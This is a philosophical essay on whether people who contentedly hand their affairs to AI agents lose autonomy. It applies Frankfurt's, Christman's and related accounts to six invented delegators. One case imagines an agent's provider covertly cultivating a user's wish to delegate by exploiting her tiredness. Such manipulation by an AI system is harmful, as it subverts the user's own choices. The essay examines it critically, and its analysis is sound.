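# Have People Who Are Content to Let AI Run Their Affairs Lost Autonomy? Testing the Main Philosophical Accounts

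## Contented delegators and the questions to ask about them

A contented delegator lets an AI agent make most decisions about their affairs and has no wish to change this. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Ana, an imaginary example, has an agent that pays her bills, moves her savings between accounts, accepts and declines invitations, and answers most letters in her name. It also plans her meals, orders the food, and books her dentist appointments and blood tests. Ana thought about this for some weeks before she began. She told the agent that she wanted no debt, dinner with her sister once a month, less salt and no missed check-ups. On Sundays she reads through what it has done, and she could take back any or all of these tasks tomorrow. She leaves them to the agent because she would rather spend the time on her choir.

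Companies already offer much of this. According to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, the Gemini assistant can call two car dealerships at once, arrange a service appointment and add it to the user's calendar. It can work out from old statements why an electricity bill came to $389, pay for purchases within a spending cap that the user sets, and help with weeknight dinners. This is Google's description of its own product, and most of the errands are single tasks that the user starts by asking. A car service also matters less than a blood test. Ana has gone further by making delegation the standing arrangement of her life, but she does not seem to have gone much further.

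Her contentment does not settle whether she has lost autonomy, because people can be content for bad reasons as well as good ones. Natalie Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Jon Elster's example of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he does not want them. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a valued employee whose employer keeps promoting other people, and who comes to think that the management jobs were never attractive. Both the fox and the employee can do what they now want, but something still seems to have gone wrong with their desires.

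The opposite danger is that an observer who discounts people's contentment whenever their way of life looks odd has a ready excuse for running their lives for them. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, asks how a concept of choice can explain the choice not to choose. Harry Frankfurt, John Christman, Andrea Westlund, Natalie Stoljar, Marina Oshana and Catriona Mackenzie have all written influentially on what autonomy requires, and their requirements differ enough that they may disagree about Ana, or about people very like her.

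### What autonomy means

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own motives and values. Philosophers who agree on little else accept something close to this. Stoljar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes autonomous people as acting on motives, reasons or values of their own. Christman's entry there, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), adds that these must not simply be imposed from outside. Both writers have their own accounts of autonomy to defend, which makes their agreement on the starting point more useful.

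The hard part of this definition is "one's own". Nobody invents their values from nothing. Ana's thrift came from her father, and her taste in food came from the town where she grew up. If inherited values didn't count as one's own, no one would be autonomous. So a theorist has to say which influences on a person are compatible with self-government. Several distinctions make the answers easier to follow.

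Christman sorts the usual conditions for autonomy into two families. Competence conditions concern abilities such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. A man too confused to follow his agent's weekly summary falls short in competence. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are really their own, which theorists often explain as a capacity to reflect on a desire and endorse it. A woman who understands the summary fully but regards her urge to delegate as an addiction falls short in authenticity. Ana and the five people introduced later are all competent in the ordinary sense that they can reason, plan and control themselves, so the arguments about them concern authenticity and their position among other people.

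Autonomy can also be local, concerning one choice or preference at one time, or global, concerning a person's life over time. Rubel and colleagues use two invented women to show that either can occur without the other. Ali runs most of her life as she pleases, but her employer routinely assigns her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for different work, so she lacks local autonomy over her projects. Bari is largely free to decide how she cooks and cares for her relatives, but she has almost no say in whether her life will consist of doing so, and so she lacks global autonomy. Similarly, Ana's decision to let the agent choose her meals could be autonomous even if a life in which she decides very little were not.

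Accounts of autonomy also divide into procedural and substantive, which is probably the most contested division. On a procedural account, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how the person forms it or reflects on it, whatever its content. A substantive account adds a requirement about value. In the strong version, this requirement applies to what the person prefers, so nobody could autonomously prefer subservience, for instance. In the weak version, it applies to the person's attitude to themselves, such as self-respect. A procedural theorist would ask how Ana came to prefer delegation, a strong substantive theorist whether anyone can autonomously prefer it, and a weak substantive theorist whether she thinks her own judgement is worth anything.

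Procedural theorists say that autonomy is self-rule, which has to include the freedom to choose badly. They object that substantive theorists, by building values into the concept, end up reserving autonomy for lives they approve of. Substantive theorists reply that people can absorb a harmful social norm so deeply that they endorse it even after careful reflection. In that case, reflection is no safeguard, because the norm has shaped the reflection too.

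Structural and historical accounts disagree about whether a person's past affects their autonomy. On a structural account, only their present desires and their attitudes toward those desires matter. On a historical account, it also matters how they came to have a preference. Two delegators may feel exactly the same about their agents today, although one reached that view alone and the other had it planted by an advertiser. A structural theorist has to judge them equally autonomous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the historical accounts to this difficulty. Critics of Frankfurt, whose account is structural, imagined a hypnotist who implants both a person's desires and their approval of those desires, and Christman developed his historical account in response.

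Finally, on relational accounts, social relations either shape autonomy or form part of it. The causal version is hard to dispute, since parents, friends and teachers help people develop the capacities for self-government, and contempt or isolation can stunt them. Constitutive accounts include social conditions in the definition of autonomy, so a change in those conditions can reduce a person's autonomy without affecting her mind. If a delegator's family mocked her decisions until she stopped trusting herself, the mockery damaged her psychologically. If her bank refuses to deal with her in person, a constitutive theorist can hold that she is less autonomous even though she thinks as clearly as before. The distinction between causal and constitutive accounts does not correspond exactly to the one between procedural and substantive accounts. Westlund, for example, places no limits on what an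 autonomous person may prefer, yet makes relations with other people part of autonomy.

### Five variations on Ana

Ben has the same arrangement as Ana. He sets the aims, reads the summaries and can cancel whenever he likes, but he never decided on the arrangement. One update switched on automatic replies, and the next switched on payments. He left the defaults alone, and it didn't occur to him to ask whether he wanted any of this.

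Carla thought about delegating as carefully as Ana did. But she does not know that the agent's provider had spent months cultivating her wish to delegate, perhaps by reminding her of small mistakes when she was tired.

Ana tells her agent what she wants and lets it work out how to get it. Daniel lets his agent choose his goals as well as the means. When it decided he should save for a house, learn Spanish and see less of an old friend, he accepted those goals as readily as he accepts its meal plans.

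Esther has the same settings as Ana and went through the same period of careful thought, but she delegates for a different reason. Ana thinks her own judgement is perfectly good and has other uses for her time, whereas Esther has absorbed the view that her judgement counts for little. The closest example in the philosophical literature is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who counts her own interests as less important than her husband's.

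Farid began exactly as Ana did, but banks, clinics and employers now deal only with agents, so he can no longer take back control. He has not tried to, and does not mind. This scenario is invented, and some businesses today are instead resisting agents. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* lists the reluctance of some big businesses to admit such agents to their systems among the obstacles to wider use. Farid's case is still useful because it is the only one of the six in which the delegation cannot be reversed.

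| Person | What differs from Ana | What the case isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nothing: she delegated after careful thought, sets the aims, reviews the results and can take everything back | The base case |
| Ben | He drifted into delegating through defaults and never considered whether he wanted it | Whether the person must have considered the matter |
| Carla | The agent's provider cultivated her wish to delegate without her knowledge | Whether the origin of the wish matters |
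| Daniel | He also lets the agent decide what he should aim at | Whether the person must choose their own aims |
| Esther | She delegates because she has absorbed the view that her own judgement counts for little | Whether the person's view of their own judgement matters |
| Farid | He can no longer take control back, because banks, clinics and employers deal only with agents | Whether the person must be able to stop |

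Changing a single fact each time shows where a disagreement comes from. Suppose one theorist judges Ana autonomous and Farid not. The only relevant difference between them is that Farid cannot stop delegating, so that theorist must think autonomy requires being able to stop. If a second theorist judges both of them autonomous, the two theorists disagree about Farid only because the second does not require this. Real cases usually differ in several ways at once. Someone who drifted into delegation under a provider's influence, thinks little of their own judgement and cannot get out might strike both theorists as lacking autonomy, but for different reasons, so their shared verdict would hide their disagreement about whether autonomy requires being able to stop.

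The method is of little use for testing an account on which Ana herself lacks autonomy, because the other five then vary a case in which autonomy is already missing. It also doesn't show how conditions combine. Drifting into the arrangement may matter only for people who cannot get out, and neither Ben's case nor Farid's would reveal that. Finally, changing one fact sometimes changes others. Daniel reviews his agent's results every Sunday, as Ana does, but he can only compare them with aims that the agent picked, so his review is a weaker check than hers.

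### Facts to establish first

Ana's story supplies by stipulation what anyone judging a real delegator would have to find out:

- What the person has handed over. This may be execution (the agent pays the insurance premium), the choice of means (it picks the insurer) or the choice of aims (it decides how much security the person ought to want).
- How the arrangement began: by decision, by default, or under somebody's influence.
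- Why the person wants it. "It saves me time" and "I would only get it wrong" can lie behind identical settings.
- Whether the person can explain it when someone challenges them, in terms of their own and not in phrases from the provider's advertising.
- Whether the person can end it, at what cost, and with whose cooperation.
- Who controls the agent: who can alter its behaviour, and who profits from its choices.

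Contented delegators can answer some of these questions but not others. Esther may well give her true reason if a friend asks. Carla cannot report what the provider did, because she does not know, and Farid may not find out that he is unable to stop until he tries. Interviewing a contented delegator is therefore a poor substitute for looking at the contract, the settings and the history.

What a person has handed over to an AI is hard to describe on a single scale. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about everyday tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Instead of simply wanting more or less automation, people distinguished execution (how much of the task the agent performs), collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (how much the agent directs the activity) and authority (whether consequential actions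 remain subject to the person's approval, review or override). These can vary separately. One respondent wanted to delegate much of the execution but keep authority, by having an agent find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any of them.

The evidence for this is stronger in some parts than in others. Respondents rated leadership and collaboration on separate scales, and after the researchers adjusted for other factors, only the wish for AI leadership was associated with a wish for more automation. The evidence about authority comes from free-text answers, and only 8.8% of the usable ones explicitly kept approval, review or the final say for the human. The scenarios were hypothetical, and most respondents already knew AI well. The survey also doesn't cover cases like Daniel's. The researchers told respondents that an AI agent acts to achieve "user-defined goals", so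 the survey cannot show how people regard handing over the goals themselves.

A user can have extensive formal authority over an agent without exercising it. Meta's personal agent Muse, as Axios describes it, works with a separate system called Sentinel, which allows a proposed action, blocks it, or sends it to the user for approval. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. But Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so they designed Muse to ask only about the more sensitive ones. A delegator who taps "approve" a hundred times a day without reading is no longer using the authority the settings provide. Control also depends on more than the user's permissions, because Muse runs on Meta's own infrastructure and the company is exploring ways to earn money from commerce through it. This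 doesn't show that Muse steers anyone, but it would matter to someone in Carla's position.

### What the person may have lost

To say that someone has lost autonomy implies that they once had it. If Ana used to eat whatever was left in the fridge at nine in the evening, it is not obvious that she governed her diet then and has stopped governing it now. A widower whose wife had always handled the money gives up very little self-direction when an agent takes over the accounts. So we should compare a person's life now with how they actually lived before, or could realistically have lived, and not with the life of an imaginary self who weighed every decision. A person who then says "yes, something is missing" or "no, nothing important" might mean any of three quite different things.

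One possible problem is that the choice to delegate was never the person's own. Carla is the most obvious candidate, though a case could also be made for Ben and Esther. On this view the fault lies in the preference, and the amount of delegation hardly matters. If the provider manufactured Carla's wish to delegate, that would be a fault even if the agent only ordered her groceries. The remedy would be to tell Carla what the provider did and let her decide again. If she kept the agent, it would be hard to still say that the choice was the provider's.

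A person might instead have chosen freely and ended up with a less self-directed life. Rubel and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the capacity to govern oneself from its successful exercise, and the autonomy of a person's preferences from the autonomy of the person. Walsh quotes Oshana, who holds that autonomy requires actual power over one's life as a whole and denies that people who abdicate their choices are fully autonomous, even when they are still able to choose. Walsh also quotes Michael Garnett, who says that the lives of deferential wives are "ghost-written", even when they chose such a life autonomously. Disclosure would not remedy this kind of loss, because there is nothing to disclose, so the person would have to start making some of the decisions again.

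The objection, which Christman sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a person may choose rationally and without manipulation to live under someone else's direction, as a recruit does on joining an army. Denying such people autonomy because of what they chose means taking sides about which lives are worth living. Walsh herself holds that a person can autonomously choose deference, even submission, if they are competent and the choice connects with their own values when they make it or as they continue in it. Defenders of the stricter view answer that people value autonomy for more than the correct procedure, and would see little value in self-government that consisted of one decision followed by decades of compliance.

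This dispute is less sharp if autonomy comes in degrees, as Marilyn Friedman and Diana Meyers, two procedural theorists whom Stoljar discusses, both believe. Christman's distinction between basic and ideal autonomy also helps. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of a responsible, independent person who can speak for themselves. Any plausible account has to grant it to most adults, because it protects them from others who would manage their lives for their own good. Very few people may reach ideal autonomy. Saying that Ana is further from the ideal than she was is a mild criticism that would apply to many busy people. Nothing in her story supports the claim that she has lost basic autonomy, which would put her in the position of a young child.

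The person may also have lost some other good but no autonomy. Ana may forget how to read a bank statement, miss the pleasure of cooking, or find that her friends resent letters she did not write. Another such good is freedom, which Christman separates from autonomy. Freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint and, on some views, the power to make one's desires effective, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) that governing oneself does not guarantee a greater range of options in future. Someone who accepts this separation can say that Farid still lives by his own values but has lost the freedom to live any other way. That might be a worse loss than a slight decline in autonomy, and any complaint he made would be against the banks,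 clinics and employers that removed the alternatives.

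## Frankfurt's test: whether the person endorses delegating

On Harry Frankfurt's account, contentment comes closer to settling whether someone has kept their autonomy than it does for any of the other five theorists. Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Wanting the cigarette is a first-order desire, a desire to do something, while wanting not to want it is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Frankfurt presented this account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson (1982) reprints it in *Free Will*, next to his own essay criticising the same kind of theory.

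Some second-order desires matter more than others. In the 1971 paper, Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew how the craving felt. The doctor wants to have the craving, but he doesn't want to take the drug. Another man wants to concentrate on his work, and he wants that desire to be the one that gets him to his desk. He has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, because he wants a particular desire to be his will, meaning the desire that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and small children are wantons, and adults can be wanton about some of their desires some of the time. A wanton may be clever and may deliberate about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

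Frankfurt illustrates the difference with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it, but always loses. He can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict takes the drug without ever considering whether he wants the craving to move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He could not have resisted, yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on.

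Frankfurt does not say that the willing addict's will is free, since the addict would have acted on his craving whatever he thought of it. So having the will one wants is different from being free to have another. Writers on autonomy have mostly taken the first idea from him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives describes his view as the claim that a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. The 1971 paper is about free will and moral responsibility, so using it to judge autonomy takes some adaptation.

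"Wholeheartedly" comes from Frankfurt's later work. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he argued that people make a desire fully their own by deciding in its favour, with no conflict left about where they stand. A rival desire may remain, but they no longer treat it as a candidate for action. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he replaced the decision with what he called satisfaction. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes his definition of it as a state of the whole mind consisting in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". Satisfied people need not be thrilled with themselves, but Frankfurt added that their lack of restlessness must come from some understanding of how things are with them, so being too distracted to feel restless would not count.

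Applied to a contented delegator, the account comes down to three steps:

1. Find the desire that actually moves the person to leave decisions to the agent.
2. Find out whether the person wants that desire to move them, would rather another did, or has no attitude either way.
3. If they do want it to move them, check that they are satisfied with this, and that their satisfaction comes from some awareness of how they live.

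Frankfurt's test does not depend on how the desire arose, what it is for, or whether the person could now do anything else.

### Why nearly everyone passes

Ana delegates because she would rather spend the time on her choir. She easily passes Frankfurt's test because she wants that preference to determine how she spends her week and feels no conflict about it.

Esther also passes, which may be surprising. She delegates because she thinks her judgement counts for little, and she regards acting on that thought as good sense. Frankfurt says in a footnote to the 1971 paper that people may form second-order volitions capriciously or irresponsibly, and that there is no essential restriction on what they base them on. His test therefore allows a poor opinion of oneself as a basis. Esther would fail only if she wished she could trust herself and regarded her deference as a weakness, which would put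 her close to the unwilling addict. Westlund reaches the same result about the Deferential Wife, who seems to have no mixed feelings about serving her husband.

Farid has lost what Frankfurt calls freedom of action. But Frankfurt says that the will of someone who can no longer do certain things, and doesn't know it, may be as free as before. Farid has never tried to take back control and doesn't mind that he can't, so he still acts on the desire he wants to act on. He passes Frankfurt's test, but he could easily stop passing it. If he woke up one morning wanting to deal with the bank himself, the agent would carry on dealing with it, and from then on the arrangement would continue without his endorsement.

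Carla has the same attitudes as Ana, so she gets the same verdict. That verdict is the least convincing of the six, and the manipulation objection below is largely about people like her.

### Whether Ben is satisfied or merely indifferent

Ben never considered whether he wanted to delegate, just as Frankfurt's wanton addict never considers whether he wants the desires he acts on. Ben therefore seems to be a wanton about delegating, though presumably not about the rest of his life. He doesn't wish to change the arrangement, but that can't show that he endorses it, because the wanton addict doesn't wish to change his motives either.

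Other passages in Frankfurt are more favorable to Ben. Even in 1971 he allowed that some people act kindly, and want to be people who do, without any forethought. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, goes further and calls identifying with the contents of one's own mind "the default condition", so ordinary that people rarely notice it. Whether they accept a desire gladly or in "weary resignation", accepting it makes it theirs, even if they do so without much thought or full awareness. Ben may well have accepted his reliance on the agent in this way, perhaps while reading a summary one Sunday and thinking that this was how he lived now.

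The same lectures still allow for wantons, however. Frankfurt says that people have to interrupt their immersion in what they are doing, look at what is going on in them, and come to some view of it, even if they do so hastily. It isn't clear that Ben has done this. He is content with the agent's work, since the bills get paid and the letters get answered. That doesn't establish that he accepts his own readiness to leave things to the agent, and nothing else in his story does.

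One way to find out is to watch Ben when his desires conflict, since that is where the addicts differ. Suppose it is his sister's birthday, and he half wants to write to her himself and half wants to let the agent do it as usual. If he lets the agent write and then feels a little ashamed, or defends the choice to himself, he cares which desire won. If he doesn't care, he is wanton about it. Asking him outright is less reliable, because the question may prompt him to reflect on the arrangement for the first time. He could then truthfully say "yes, I'm happy with it" without revealing much about his attitude over the previous year.

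For the same reason, Ben could easily come to pass Frankfurt's test. Only present attitudes count, so he would pass if he thought about the arrangement for five minutes and decided that he may as well keep it. His contentment alone is not enough, but this minimal acceptance would be, and most people who had read a weekly summary of their affairs for a year would probably have reached it.

### Endorsing the arrangement and endorsing the choices

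All of these verdicts concern the standing arrangement. They may change if we ask instead about each choice that the agent makes.

Daniel's case is the clearest. In another footnote to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt mentions a man who admires someone so much that he wants to share that person's motives, whatever they are. Oddly, the man wants a desire to be his will before he has the desire, and Frankfurt does not resolve the puzzle. Daniel is in much the same position, except that he defers to software. He may wholeheartedly want to want whatever the agent selects, but this does not yet give him a desire to learn Spanish. If he takes to Spanish and is glad of it, he has acquired the desire and endorsed it, so he passes Frankfurt's test for that aim too. If he sits through the lessons only because the agent chose them, he wants to comply, and learning Spanish is not one of his aims. Daniel accepts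 the agent's goals readily in the story, so he probably passes both for the delegation and for the particular aims. He would no longer pass for the particular aims if he missed his old friend and wanted that feeling to move him to act.

Ana's agent raises a different difficulty, because Frankfurt's steps apply to the desires that move a person. When the agent picks an insurer, the choice doesn't come from a desire of Ana's for that insurer. She can approve or disapprove of the choice afterwards, but she had no motive for making it that a second-order volition could endorse. The nearest equivalent test is whether the choice agrees with what she cares about.

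In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan imagines a hiring manager, Hallie, who wants to find a qualified person for an entry-level job and to treat all the applicants fairly. A résumé filter cuts more than 250 applications to 15, she interviews six people, and the one she hires does well. Karlan thinks she has very probably failed her own commitment to fairness. Studies have found that human recruiters were more likely to call back applicants with male, white-sounding names than applicants with identical résumés but names associated with minorities, and filtering software may make such biases worse. He calls the result inauthentic, meaning that Hallie did not act on ideals she sincerely held at the time.

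Karlan sets autonomy aside because people can freely act against their own values, so Hallie's case is not evidence that she has lost autonomy. It does show that the two levels can differ, since she endorses using the filter but would be dismayed to learn what it did. Ana could have the same experience if her agent bought groceries from a company whose treatment of its drivers disgusts her. She would notice this in her Sunday review if she recognised the company's name. She would be less likely to notice a problem like Hallie's, because studying the fifteen résumés would teach Hallie nothing about the ones she never saw.

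A reasonable test would require Ana to endorse the arrangement with a fair idea of the mistakes it produces, and to object when a choice goes against something she cares about. She meets this requirement as long as she keeps reading the summaries. Requiring her to endorse every choice would be too strict, because nobody with an accountant could do that, and many choices don't involve any of a person's commitments (Karlan's example is chocolate or vanilla ice cream).

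Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), is fairly relaxed about this kind of outsourcing. He considers whether it threatens several conditions that philosophers have placed on autonomy, including Frankfurt's agreement between lower- and higher-order preferences. People who follow a recommendation they don't understand may still understand why they defer to the assistant. He sees a serious problem only when the deferring itself becomes completely automatic, which is roughly the worry about Ben. He also thinks an assistant might improve the agreement between a person's preferences by learning what they prefer and filtering out options that don't fit. For example, Ana wants to eat less salt but might eat crisps at nine in the evening if she had them, and her agent has not ordered any.

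This depends on which preferences the assistant learns. One that learned from Ana's purchases would detect her craving for crisps long before her wish to be rid of it, and it might serve the craving at the expense of that second-order desire. Danaher was also writing about assistants that mostly made recommendations and left the final choice to the user, whereas Ana's agent books the appointment and pays the bill. His reassurance still applies to her decision to delegate, but less to what happens afterwards.

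### The regress and the authority of higher-order desires

If a first-order desire needs a second-order desire to make it one's own, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order one, and so on without end. In 1971 Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants without reservation to act on his wish to work can say that no further question arises. Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that to call a commitment decisive is just to refuse, arbitrarily, to continue the series.

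Frankfurt conceded in the 1987 paper that his wording had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts, and he drew a comparison with arithmetic. People who have checked a sum could go on checking it forever, but they can reasonably stop when the results agree and they have no reason to expect another check to differ. Ana stopped deliberating after some weeks in much the same way. Satisfaction removes the regress altogether, because an absence of restlessness is not another desire and so needs no endorsement.

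Peeters objects that the first answer makes identification too strong a condition, since people would need an obsessive degree of self-control to keep sorting their desires into accepted and rejected. He draws on David Velleman's discussion of a patient of Freud's who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks that disowning the hatred made the man ill. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness and identification does not. That is correct, but the worry remains, because a delegator who reports being entirely happy with the agent may have pushed a doubt aside without resolving it. Peeters argues that the second answer, satisfaction, makes the condition too weak and fits poorly with Frankfurt's own view that persons take an active part in forming their wills. Frankfurt's requirement of some self-understanding helps, but Ben's case shows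 how little self-understanding may be enough to meet it.

Watson's other objection would remain even if the regress stopped at the second order. In his introduction to *Free Will*, he says that higher-order desires are only further desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them. The hierarchy then can't explain identification, because it matters only if the person already identifies with the higher-order desire. Watson proposes distinguishing what people desire from what they value, or judge to be worthwhile. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything worthwhile in doing so. On this proposal, Ana would need to judge that leaving her affairs to the agent is worthwhile.

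Frankfurt's later answer, in the 2004 lectures, is that a desire gets its authority from the person's acceptance of it, not from its rank. A desire by itself only leaves the person to decide whether to accept it or shut it out. This seems a better statement of his view, although other people still have to take identification on the person's word. Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that the 1992 version fails because it rests on people's own attitudes towards their desires. For the six delegators, moving from endorsing to valuing makes little difference. Ana, Carla and Esther all want to want delegation and also judge it worthwhile. Ben would do slightly worse, because he would need to have judged delegation worthwhile, which is perhaps more than weary acceptance.

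### A manipulator who supplies the endorsement

Watson also doubts that Frankfurt's account can deal with indoctrination. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like the lives it assigns them, might have second-order volitions and act on them successfully. Watson admits that the same objection applies to his own account. A manipulator could shape what people value as well as what they want.

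Frankfurt accepts the consequence. In the 1971 paper, he imagines that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and he concludes that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully, but not solely, responsible for the light going on. In the later lectures, he rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped produce them. He argues instead that people become responsible by identifying with what they find in themselves, however it got there.

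This is reasonable because everyone's values come partly from outside. Danaher similarly argues, in defence of AI assistants, that culture, religion and the state have always shaped what people want and which options they see, and that no way of presenting choices is neutral. If the thrift Ana learned from her father counts as her own, we need a reason why a wish Carla got from a company doesn't count as hers.

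Carla's responsibility and her self-government are probably separate matters, and Frankfurt's two switches bear only on her responsibility. If her agent forgets a bill that she could have checked, she can't put all the blame on the provider for talking her into delegating. It doesn't follow that she is directing her life. The provider worked on her for months, and could have gone on changing its reminders until she approved, so her approval is poor evidence of what she would have wanted otherwise. Danaher counts manipulation as the most challenging of the risks he considers, and he takes seriously Karen Yeung's worry about "hypernudging", in which software continually adjusts how it presents options to a particular person. He thinks that this differs from older kinds of nudging only in degree, and often amounts to personalisation. That may be right about a shopping assistant, but it is harder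 to accept when the assistant is offering to control the rest of Carla's affairs itself.

### Dworkin's and Friedman's versions

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a hierarchical theory at about the same time as Frankfurt, tried to deal with such cases by adding a condition called procedural independence. A person's reflection on their desires counts only if hypnosis, manipulation, deception or something similar has not subverted it. Carla fails this condition if the provider's reminders worked by catching her when she was tired and doubting herself. If the provider had sent her an honest record of her mistakes one morning and left her to think about it, she might have passed, even though she ended with the same wish. So the condition needs a way to distinguish influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it. Christman proposes, very roughly, asking whether Carla would accept how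 her wish arose.

By the time of *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin had also stopped requiring people to identify with their desires. He instead required the capacity to ask whether to accept a desire and to change it if the answer is no. Ben can meet this standard much more easily, because he is able to raise the question of delegating even though he never has. Applying it also doesn't require guessing what he silently accepted.

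Dworkin declined to add a second condition, substantive independence, which would require people to make their own decisions rather than hand them to others. (Oshana uses the same phrase for a different condition, about a person's social position.) He left it out because it would put autonomy in conflict with loyalty, love, promises and every other commitment that lets someone else's needs or judgement determine what one does. Christman's army recruit would lack autonomy simply because he had enlisted. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begs to go to the Sirens. Odysseus temporarily gives up his liberty but still directs his life, because being tied up is part of his own plan. Ana's instruction about salt is a mild version of this. Farid's position is less like Odysseus's than it first appears, since he never asked anyone to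 close off the alternatives.

Marilyn Friedman agrees that people can autonomously choose a life in which they make fewer choices. On her account, a choice is autonomous when it reflects wants and values that matter deeply to the person and that they reaffirm on reflection, without too much interference from coercion or manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she applies this to a far more serious case than delegating errands, that of a woman who stays with an abusive partner. The woman could in principle have thought critically about staying, rejected the alternatives and endorsed her choice. She may value her marriage or her religion above her own future autonomy. Friedman would still call her choice autonomous, but less so than if she had also valued remaining self-governing.

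This seems to describe Daniel more fairly than simply saying he passes the test. If he has thought about it and cares more about an untroubled life than about choosing his own goals, then handing them over is his own choice, but he is less autonomous in making it than he would be if he cared about continuing to choose. Ana's case is milder because she gives up her evenings of paperwork but keeps her aims and the power to stop.

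## Christman's test: whether the person would accept how the preference arose

Frankfurt's test gives Carla and Ana the same verdict because they now feel the same about delegating. John Christman thinks the months the provider spent influencing Carla may matter too. Whether they do depends on what Carla herself, rather than an outsider, would think of that influence if she knew about it.

In the first version of this account, Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, judged a desire by how the person regarded, or would have regarded, the process that produced it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

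1. They attended to how the desire was developing and did not resist, or they would not have resisted if they had attended.
2. No factor that inhibits self-reflection influenced this lack of resistance, or would have influenced it.
3. The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The hypothetical part of the first condition matters most in practice, because few people watch their desires develop. Ana did not notice her father teaching her thrift, but she meets the condition if she would have let him continue had she noticed. The second condition is meant to stop the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Ana doesn't need a further desire approving of her approval if nothing was interfering with her ability to reflect.

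Christman sets a low standard of rationality. A person's beliefs must not obviously contradict each other, and their preferences must be transitive. If Ana prefers the agent to an accountant, and an accountant to doing her own accounts, she must also prefer the agent to doing her own accounts. Christman refuses to require objectively good reasons for a desire, because a standard detached from what people know and want would no longer describe self-government. Ana's delegation could therefore be autonomous even if it is a mistake.

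### From resisting a process to rejecting its result

Christman published a revised version of the test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), and Quante quotes it in full in *Autonomous by default* (2012). The original test covered every desire, but the revised one covers only a person's basic values and commitments. Unlike ordering onions through an AI agent, leaving most of one's decisions to it probably counts as a basic commitment.

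The revised conditions require competence and authenticity. To be competent, the person must be able to form effective intentions based on the commitment and have a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on their other basic motives. Authenticity requires that the person would not be alienated from the commitment if they reflected on it, and on an adequate description of its history, at length, in a variety of conditions and without distortion. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the commitment cannot be part of an acceptable story of one's life, given who one has been over time.

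Christman writes "feeling and judging", so on a strict reading alienation requires both, and a woman who concludes that her reliance on an agent is regrettable but feels nothing about it is not alienated. *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, a chapter Christman published between the two versions, describes alienation as fairly intense. Alienated people feel bad about a trait and constricted by it, as if by an external force. They want to repudiate it, and their motivation to act on it is weak or conflicted.

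The revision deals with a problem Mele had noticed. The 1991 version requires rationality only in reflection on how a desire developed, so a person could form a desire properly and lose control of it later. Mele imagines a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and briefly feels like staying put. She has a policy of ignoring such shouts, so the stray desire does not make her less autonomous when she runs. She might be less autonomous, he says, if she judged it best not to run and could not control her desire to start. Ana might be in that state in a few years, judging that she ought to ring the bank herself but handing the call to the agent every time. The care she took at the beginning would still satisfy the 1991 conditions. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. Under the 2009 version, Ana would have to reflect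 on her reliance as it is now, and she might well be alienated from it.

Christman also changed what the person has to accept. The test now depends on her attitude to the trait in light of its history, and she can disapprove of the history itself. In the chapter, he says that someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. She might fail under the 1991 wording, because she would have resisted the upbringing if she had seen how restrictive it was.

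Christman's requirement of non-alienation is easier to meet than the wholehearted endorsement he takes Frankfurt to require. He thinks some internal conflict is unavoidable and that an ironic acceptance of it may be healthy. Someone who finds it slightly ridiculous that software chooses her onions, but doesn't want to change this, is not alienated.

### Applying the test to the six

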